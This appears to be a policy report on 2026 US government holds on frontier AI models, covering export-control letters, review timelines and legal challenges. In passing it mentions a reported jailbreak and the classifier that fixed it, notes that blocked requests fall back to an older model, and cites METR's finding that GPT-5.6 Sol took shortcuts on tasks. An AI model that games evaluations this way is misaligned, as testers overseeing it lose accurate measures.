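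By the 18th, Politico had reported that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal to jointly develop a way of judging when a jailbreak is dangerous. Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

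The repair probably changed less than that figure suggests. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's test. Unless Opus 4.8's separate safeguards block the request too, a determined user can still get much the same help. This fits Anthropic's claim that the help was never dangerous, and suggests the new classifier mattered mostly because it gave officials something specific to accept. Stamos had advised Lutnick to do just that, telling Hendrix that the government should call Anthropic's small changes "a victory" and lift the restrictions.

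On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that there had been "significant progress". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted its main terms. The letter allowed Mythos 5 to return to the organisations listed in its Annex A and to their foreign employees. The third letter, four days later, removed the requirement altogether.

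| Lutnick's letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Power he kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign country or foreign person | Same | Requirement runs "until further notice" |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for Annex A organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | May change the list "at any time" |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | May reimpose the requirement |

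Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, became available again before Fable 5. This order makes sense if officials wanted to control either who used each model or how it behaved, though it seems backwards if they were worried about a jailbreak. They could control who used Mythos 5 by limiting access to a short list of known organisations. Fable 5 was on general sale, so they had to rely on its safeguards, and the government needed more time to be satisfied with them. Because of the wording, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June but apparently had to wait another four days for Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards.

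Lutnick announced the end of the controls in a post on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, a White House official insisted that GPT-5.6 needed no permission. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 through its own products on 1 July and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

Stamos thought it was lucky that Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, because few companies had come to depend on it. He expected that recalling Opus 4.8 in the same way would have broken systems around the world, and he agreed with another engineer that companies should keep an open-weight model as a backup. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

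### The price of lifting the controls

According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote in his last letter that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

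Anthropic's post of 30 June was more detailed and promised more. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic would give the government earlier access, including to the safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help the testers. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks to the government and show officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them. It also offered "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, which Lutnick's list, as reported, does not mention. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation with government testers. But Anthropic set out all of it on the day the restrictions ended, so it's hard to tell how much it would have offered voluntarily.

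Anthropic also began drafting the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond what other tools already offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could learn it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, but there is too little public information to score the others. A shared scale would have given both sides clearer criteria to argue over on 12 June. Its weakness is that developers are writing it and would presumably do much of the scoring, and the government had not adopted it when Anthropic announced it.

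Lutnick's conditions are much vaguer. He did not define which changes in circumstances would bring the licence requirement back, and a promise to work on protocols for future models has no obvious end. The law firm Spencer Fane called the result a ceasefire, "not peace treaty". Anthropic seems to have been cautious too, since it kept consulting the government about further Mythos 5 partners after 30 June, although no export requirement obliged it to.

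In August, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and three other senators complained in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* that the department and Anthropic had settled the matter "outside of public view". They asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability. They also asked what legal authority officials had to press a developer to change a model by raising the prospect of an export control, and whether anyone kept a record when they did.

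## How many days models spend under review

The government kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, from Lutnick's order on 12 June to the model's return on 1 July, but news reports gave different figures for this period. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported a 20-day showdown, probably because it counted both the first and last days. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) rounded down to two weeks. The hold on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, so Bove's figure makes it look as if the government treated the two developers almost alike.

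People use "review" for three different periods. Government access is the time officials have a model before anyone else outside the company. A limited preview is the time between first use by approved customers and general release. A withdrawal is the time a model already on sale spends off the market. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 applies only to government access. All the 2026 holds whose dates outsiders can determine were previews or withdrawals.

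### Nineteen days, fourteen days and thirteen

The durations below are in calendar days, calculated by subtracting the first date from the last. A preview runs from the day approved customers get the model to the day anyone can buy it. A withdrawal runs from the day of the order to the day customers get the model back or, if that date is unpublished, to the day officials allowed its return. A preview or withdrawal counts only if an official order or request caused it.

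For models released since the summer, the release date is public but the start date of any government access is not. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates the launch of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to 1 September and mentions no review. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside testers, UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November release, but does not report how long they spent on it.

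| Model | Clock | From | To | Days | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Withdrawal | 12 June | 1 July | 19 | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | Withdrawal | 12 June | 26 June | 14 | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, other partners | Withdrawal | 12 June | 1 July at the earliest | 19 or more | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | OpenAI (start), Axios (end) |
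| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government access | Not public | 9 June | Unknown | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | Government access | Not public | 26 June | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Government access, if any | Not public | 1 September | Unknown | Axios |
| GPT-6 Astra | Government access | Not public | 3 September | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Government access, if any | Not public | November | Unknown | Help Net Security |

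The figure of 12 days that often appears for GPT-5.6 leaves out both the first day and the last.

The totals slightly overstate how long officials took. They lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access a day later. Axios' source said officials cleared GPT-5.6 on 7 July, after 11 days, and OpenAI launched it two days later. The White House denies having cleared anything, so the 11-day figure rests on that source alone.

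Some customers waited longer, including those who used Fable 5 through other companies' clouds. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available* notes that free ChatGPT users never got GPT-5.6 Sol and received the smaller Luna about a month after Sol's launch. OpenAI made that choice itself, so this report counts a preview as over once anyone can buy the model.

Counting 13 days of delay also assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Its announcement that day gives no original launch date. The real delay was longer if engineers had finished the model earlier and waited for officials, and shorter if they still had work to do on the safeguards. Altman had told his staff by 25 June that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", which is close to the 13 days it took.

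Repairs and meetings explain much of the 19 days for Fable 5. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers came to Washington to show they had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged the fixes inadequate and asked for more. Agency heads then gave their approval one after another. ONCD, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also joined the technical talks. One source thought far more agencies took part than a single technical issue would normally need. The official's account seems to conflict with the praise for the safeguards that Anthropic attributed to CAISI, though testers can praise safeguards overall and still want a particular flaw fixed. People familiar with the talks later told Axios that a future process would need timelines.

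Three durations are a very small sample, and they are not fully independent. Two of them come from a single decision, because one letter withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All three fell between 12 June and 9 July, when many of the same offices were dealing with both companies. OpenAI was holding daily technical talks with officials by the time Anthropic's models came back. The government also hadn't finished its framework, and Semafor described officials as still rushing to complete it shortly before the 1 August deadline.

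The sample shows that officials could settle a case in under three weeks without a written procedure, even when a model had alarmed them. It doesn't show how long a review under the August framework takes or whether reviews are getting faster. It is also poor evidence that officials favoured OpenAI, because Anthropic had a reported jailbreak to fix, whereas officials asked OpenAI to wait as a precaution.

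### Delays that developers choose

Delays that companies impose on themselves should not count as days under government review. OpenAI imposed two such delays in 2026. In August it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk policy, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of September it pulled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its own safety concerns, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

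Astra's launch also looked a little like a preview, lasting one day. On 3 September OpenAI gave the model only to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Business and Pro customers started getting it the next day (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Altman apologised to customers for a "messy" rollout (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*), which points to poor planning at OpenAI more than to a request from Washington.

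The two kinds of delay are harder to separate when they overlap. The government reviewed Astra before its release, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the extra tests and safeguards the company worked on in the weeks before that release. If OpenAI would not have been ready any sooner, the review did not delay the release, even if officials had the model for a month. The length of a review therefore doesn't show how much delay it caused, since even a short review can hold up a model that is otherwise ready.

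The table could also miss delays that the government caused, because a developer that expects officials to object may hold a model back and call it caution. The most important doubtful case is Anthropic's five-week wait before widening access to Mythos Preview. It would be the longest hold of the year, but the table omits it because outsiders don't know whether the White House's objection caused it.

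The GPT-5.6 delay counts as the government's, whether or not OpenAI could have refused, because the company gave the government's request as the reason for its preview. The White House maintains that companies alone decide when to release, which would make even this delay OpenAI's own decision.

### Why nobody knows how long the government had a model

Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed the government had reviewed Astra, but does not say when the review began.

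The known dates barely narrow down how long officials had Astra before its launch on 3 September. Semafor reported that Altman was due to brief Bessent and Lutnick in late July as part of an effort to explain OpenAI's latest model to policymakers. That model was probably Astra, but officials could have been briefed on it without having access to it. Officials explained the new framework to companies on 4 August. If they received Astra that day, they had it for 30 days before the launch. They may have had it for one week, or for longer than the order allows if testers started informally in July.

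For GPT-5.6, the public record gives a minimum length for OpenAI's talks with officials, but not for officials' access to the model. The talks about its release began before 12 June, at least 14 days before the preview and 27 before the general launch. Axios reported that the White House had been able to "preview its abilities", which could mean anything from a demonstration to full testing. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 also leaves out the length of access. The company wrote on 12 June that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total "in the weeks leading up to the launch". That total can't be converted into a number of days for any one tester. When Anthropic later promised the government "expanded early access" to future models, it again gave no number of days.

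It is also hard to tell when review of other developers' models began. Google DeepMind and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, and Meta sent staff to the August briefing, but neither fact establishes a start date for Gemini 4, Grok, Muse Wonder (Meta's most capable model family) or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced the shelved version in November.

The secrecy of the framework explains many of these gaps. When a model is released without any mention of a review, an outsider can't tell whether the government cleared it in two days, had it for 30, or never saw it. An average could include only the cases that leaked or that a company chose to mention. Contested reviews are probably more likely to leak than smooth ones, which would make the average too long.

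Secrecy about dates is harder to justify than secrecy about the tests. A review's start date would tell rivals how close a company is to releasing a model, but it gives away very little after the launch. The 28 withheld messages about trusted partners might supply some of the missing dates. Even with the customers' names blacked out, the date on each message would show roughly when officials approved someone for early access.

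### Thirty days in other fields

The length of the review period looks like a political compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft called for 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order set 30. None of these figures came with a public estimate of how long the tests take.

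Several American regulators work to a clock that starts at about the same length, and their rules answer questions that the order leaves open.

| Process | Length | What stops or resets the clock | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a covered frontier model | Up to 30 days | Not specified | Not specified |
| Classification of certain encryption products for export | 30 days | Officials put the request on hold | The company may export to most destinations |
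| Permission to start a clinical trial | 30 days | Officials order a clinical hold | The trial may begin |
| Review of a foreign investment | 45 days, then up to 45 more; 15 more in extraordinary cases | A government shutdown pauses it; refiling restarts it | The committee must finish or send the case to the president, who has 15 days |
| Approval of a new drug | About 12 months from submission, or 8 with priority | Major new data can add 3 months; a rejection ends the round | The drug stays off the market |

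Export review of encryption products is the closest match, because the Commerce Department bureau that handled Anthropic's export order also runs it. A company that wants to export certain encryption products, such as some chips and programming toolkits, asks the bureau to classify them. If 30 days pass without an answer, the company can start exporting to most of the world under a standing exception to the licence rules. Officials can pause the 30 days when they need more information or more time to classify the product correctly, so the company's protection depends on officials not abusing the pause.

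If the FDA doesn't act in time, a company can start testing a new drug on people but can't start selling one. Testing may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a hold. If it does, it must answer within 30 days once the company has responded in full to its objections. For sales, the FDA aims to decide most applications within 10 months of accepting the file, or six for a priority drug, and accepting the file takes about two months. So when Kevin Hassett compared AI review to drug approval in May, he was describing a process in which the developer bears all the losses from official delay.

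Executive Order 14409 doesn't require developers to get permission before launching a model, so on paper they are better off than the drug company. But a developer can't be sure what officials will do if it launches while they still have questions, whereas the encryption exporter has a written rule for that case.

The lack of a rule about pauses could also hurt the testers. METR, a nonprofit, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle on its own and found that the model often took shortcuts to the right answer. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports METR's results as 11.3 hours if the shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Sorting out a result like that takes people and time, so government testers who hit the same problem on day 25 might well ask the developer informally to wait.

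Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that companies slowing their own releases should think less about a fixed delay than about having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. A fixed limit conflicts with that idea, but it protects the developer from a reviewer who always wants more time. Foreign investment review tries to combine fixed limits with enough time. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, has firm deadlines. When it needs longer, companies often withdraw their case and file it again, which restarts the deadlines. Nippon Steel did so in September 2024 during the review of its bid for U.S. Steel, and the decision moved past that November's presidential election. Companies usually agree to refile because their deal would otherwise be refused.

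The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic also set time limits. Under a 1995 executive order, agencies must settle a licence application or send it to the president within 90 days, not counting various pauses. A reviewing department that does not respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Anthropic would have needed a separate licence for each recipient, so informal bargaining got Fable 5 back far sooner than the formal process would have.

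Developers can at least plan for the part of the wait that the order describes. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, advises them to build the 30 days into their schedules, assess their models' hacking skill early, and make sure staff have the security clearances needed for classified tests. Clearances can take months, so a company that applies only once its model is finished may lose more time waiting for them than it does to the 30-day window.

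A finished review protects an AI developer much less than it protects a foreign investor. Filing with the investment committee is often voluntary too, but many companies file because once the committee clears a deal, the government can reopen it only in narrow circumstances, such as false information or a serious breach of the agreed terms. The June order gives reviewed models no similar protection. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but three days after the launch the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw the model.

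## What the law lets the government do, and how a developer can challenge it

Section 3 of the June order ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a licensing requirement for new AI models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence.

Both could happen because the disclaimer covers only what "this section" authorises. Officials can't cite Section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but Section 5 of the order preserves "the authority granted by law" to each department and its head. In 2018, Congress had given the Commerce Department the power to require export licences. Lutnick used that power and left the voluntary scheme formally unchanged.

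Trump could have ordered Lutnick not to use export controls against models that had been through review, which would have given developers something in return for taking part. That protection would have been weak, because a president can revoke his own order and Section 5 gives no one rights they could enforce in court. So a developer that wants to challenge a hold has to rely on the statute officials are using, if there is one, and on the Constitution.

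| Tool | Statute | Trigger | Penalty | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence requirement | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A technology essential to national security, or a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Fines, prison, loss of the right to export | Very narrow |
| Supply-chain exclusion, older law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Risk that "an adversary" may subvert a national security system | Loss of contracts for those systems | Federal trial court |
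| Supply-chain exclusion, newer law | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Risk that "any person" may manipulate a product the government buys | Loss of sales to the agency, including through its contractors | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Informal request | None | None | None in law | A constitutional claim, if the request was really a threat |

### Export licences

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The 2018 act lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A department regulation lets it require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

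Neither fits a worldwide ban well. The regulation concerns spies in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for extending that worry so broadly. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has usually written such letters about specific buyers and has often followed them with public rules.

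The clause on emerging technologies has a different problem, because the same part of the act requires an interagency and public-notice process. In their June letter, released by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members asked whether the department had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler claimed that no interagency review was needed, S&P Global reported, but his claim doesn't address the public-notice requirement.

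The larger question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export law, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. All three were still on the department's website in June. A pending bill would extend the law to remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the law doesn't cover it yet.

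Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on the department's software rules. Showing a foreigner in the United States the source code of a controlled program, the version people write and read, counts as a deemed export. Giving the same person the object code, the version the machine runs, does not, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The department would probably reply that rivals can copy a model by distillation, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. But if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it's hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access through a chat window one. The argument is good on the rules as written but weaker as policy, because companies do distil models, as Anthropic has often complained.

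The department has a stronger case for controlling weights. Rozenshtein thinks they fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself. The department could probably stop an American company from sending its weights abroad or giving its foreign engineers access to them without stretching the law much. The exception for published software suits an open-weight model that anyone can download far better than Fable 5, whose weights never left the servers Anthropic used.

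The penalties discourage companies from testing any of this by ignoring a letter. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines don't require proof of intent. The act caps them at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the department raises the dollar figure with inflation. These limits apply to each violation, so if officials counted every foreign user separately, a thousand users could expose a developer to $300 million in civil fines. The department can also bar a company from exporting.

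A company that complies and then sues faces a different obstacle. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a judge strike down an agency decision that is arbitrary or badly reasoned, but Congress exempted decisions under the export act from that kind of review. Anthropic therefore could not simply have asked a judge whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a product worldwide.

It could still have argued that Lutnick had gone beyond the powers Congress gave him, but that argument is very hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the Commerce Department's export blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour. The court required the company to show that officials had violated a clear command in the statute. If a court thought the status of remote access was merely debatable, the department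 would probably win.

No court has ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded the export act. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the firm that represented Legion, reports that the company dropped the case after access returned. Any developer challenging a hold of two or three weeks would face the same problem, because the hold would end before the lawsuit did. Judges can continue to hear a case when the government has stopped voluntarily but might start again, and Anthropic could have argued this because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

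### Supply-chain exclusions

A supply-chain exclusion stops a federal agency, and often its contractors, from using a company's products, but it doesn't delay a release. Pentagon officials used it against Anthropic in the dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei an ultimatum on 24 February 2026. If Amodei didn't accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by 5 p.m. on the 27th, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats conflict, because the first treats the company as a security risk and the second treats its products as necessary for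 national defence.

Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation came on 3 March, under two statutes.

Congress passed the older statute in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems through foreign-made technology. It defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Officials must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, to include manipulation by "any person". Under the 2018 act, a company usually gets notice and a chance to reply before it is excluded, but officials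 can act first if they find an urgent national security need, as Hegseth did.

Under the 2018 act, a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit directly (Anna Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). A challenge under the older law starts in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore sued in both Washington and California on 9 March.

### Two courts, two results

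In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The government then dropped Michael's claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

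The remaining reason was a lack of trust, which officials attributed largely to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found this to be retaliation for speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. It failed to show this, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which would be odd if officials suspected the company of sabotage.

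Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, that it didn't meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no power to make contractors boycott it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a fair reason to cancel a contract, but a much weaker reason for barring an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its payroll.

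The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, sided with the government on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the dangers of judges managing military technology in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required malice. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out an altered update.

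The wording of the statutes explains part of the split, since "any person" covers an American supplier more easily than "an adversary" does. It can't explain the whole split, because the majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims that had succeeded in California. On those claims, the judges seem to have differed mainly over how far to trust the Pentagon. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job.

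As of early December 2026, Lin's ruling blocked the designation under the older law, but the one under the newer law stood, so contractors that use Claude in federal work still had a problem. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and its petition complained of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on rehearing had appeared by 5 December.

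### Would these arguments work against a hold?

Legally, a retaliation claim is well suited to challenging a hold on a model's release. Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or customer, but Judge Lin denied it that leeway because its actions against Anthropic went far beyond a contract. An order that stops a company from selling to the public is an even clearer use of state power.

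Retaliation would be harder to prove here than in the Pentagon case. Trump and Hegseth had published their anger on social media, whereas Lutnick's letter was about military intelligence, and the government could point to a real jailbreak. Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth celebrated the export order, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. That would help Anthropic a little, but Hegseth didn't sign the letter. In a 2026 case involving a federal employees' union, which Lin had to distinguish, another appeals court found that hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points did not prove retaliation, because the government would have issued the order challenged in that case anyway.

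A due-process claim may be the better one, since a court could order the Commerce Department to share its evidence and hear a reply without deciding for itself how dangerous Fable 5 was. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that, unless there was real urgency, officials had to warn the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Anthropic says it got a phone call, 90 minutes and no details.

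The government would argue that the matter was urgent, but the evidence that weaker models could do the same tasks would undercut that argument. Even if a developer won the right to a hearing, its model could stay off the market in the meantime. In Hesai's case, the judges sent the listing back to the Pentagon without cancelling it. A month later, another D.C. Circuit panel rejected Anthropic's own due-process claim.

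### Requests backed by pressure

When officials only make a request, as they did with GPT-5.6, a developer can't argue that they exceeded a statute, because they aren't relying on one. The main objection comes from cases about officials who pressured private companies to silence someone. In 1963 the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending booksellers notices about "objectionable" books. The commission couldn't ban a book, but it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited the shops after the notices went out.

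The modern case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, was investigating some of them over policies linked to the gun lobby. According to the NRA, she told executives at one insurer, Lloyd's, that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not use their power over one party to punish another's speech. To tell the two apart, courts consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A plaintiff who proves coercion may still not receive damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying them.

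Some of this would have helped OpenAI in June. Officials had power over the company and had just used it on a competitor. But nothing public shows that anyone mentioned consequences, and OpenAI described its preview as a choice. A bigger problem is that Vullo was accused of targeting the NRA's advocacy. If officials delayed GPT-5.6 only because it was good at hacking, they were not obviously suppressing anyone's opinions. The precedent would fit much better if officials threatened to delay a model in order to change its answers about politics or stop its developer criticising them.

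Customers left off a partner list are in an even weaker position. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed social network users' claim that officials had pressed the networks to remove posts, because the users hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the networks' own policies, had caused their losses. A software firm missing from OpenAI's list would have to prove that the White House had kept it off.

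A developer might instead ask a court to treat the request as an agency decision. Lin treated Hegseth's post on X that way because it stated a definite position and demanded immediate compliance. A polite call asking a company to wait does neither of those things. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most companies have joined. If that happens here, officials may rarely need to say anything a court could recognise as a demand.

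### Code as speech

A rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that American courts accept least readily. Encryption cases in the 1990s tested whether that protection extends to software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965. Those safeguards require the censor to decide quickly, a court to review the decision promptly, and the censor to justify the ban before a judge.

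The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but officials relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court agreed that year, in law professor Peter Junger's case, that source code is protected speech, but did not decide whether the rules were unconstitutional. In 1996, a trial judge in Washington had sided with the government over a disk of encryption code, even though anyone could export the same code printed in a book. The cases therefore established less than people often claim.

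Lutnick's requirement would have failed the censorship safeguards. It ran "until further notice", no rule guaranteed a quick ruling by a judge, and it left Anthropic to bring any lawsuit. But a court would apply those safeguards only if it first found that the order restricted speech. The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that they were not calling all software expressive, and a file of weights is closer to object code than to anything a scientist could read. The model's answers are more likely to count as speech, since they are mostly words and people want to read them. Even so, in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

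The government would argue that it was restricting a hacking tool. That argument is strong for attack code, but the June order also stopped Fable 5 from writing lesson plans and wedding speeches. The order's breadth, which is also a problem for the department under export law, would help a challenger argue that it was a prior restraint. No court has decided whether a hold on a hosted model is one.

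### Conditions on release

The last objection is to what officials may demand in exchange for lifting a hold. The government generally can't withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even when it could have refused the benefit for other reasons. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that fought AIDS abroad with federal money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, officials could not offer a developer a faster review on the condition that it drop a lawsuit or stop criticising the Pentagon. This is probably the simplest constitutional argument to apply to a hold, because the developer's own speech is plainly protected, whether or not its model is.

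It is harder to say when the government can demand property, because two Supreme Court cases point in opposite directions. In 1984 Monsanto objected to the government's use of trade secrets it had submitted for pesticide approval. The Court held that a company that submits data knowing the terms has made a fair exchange for permission to sell. In 2015 the Court refused to apply that reasoning to raisin growers, who had to give up part of their crop to sell the rest. It said that selling raisins was not a special government benefit and that the earlier case had been about hazardous chemicals.

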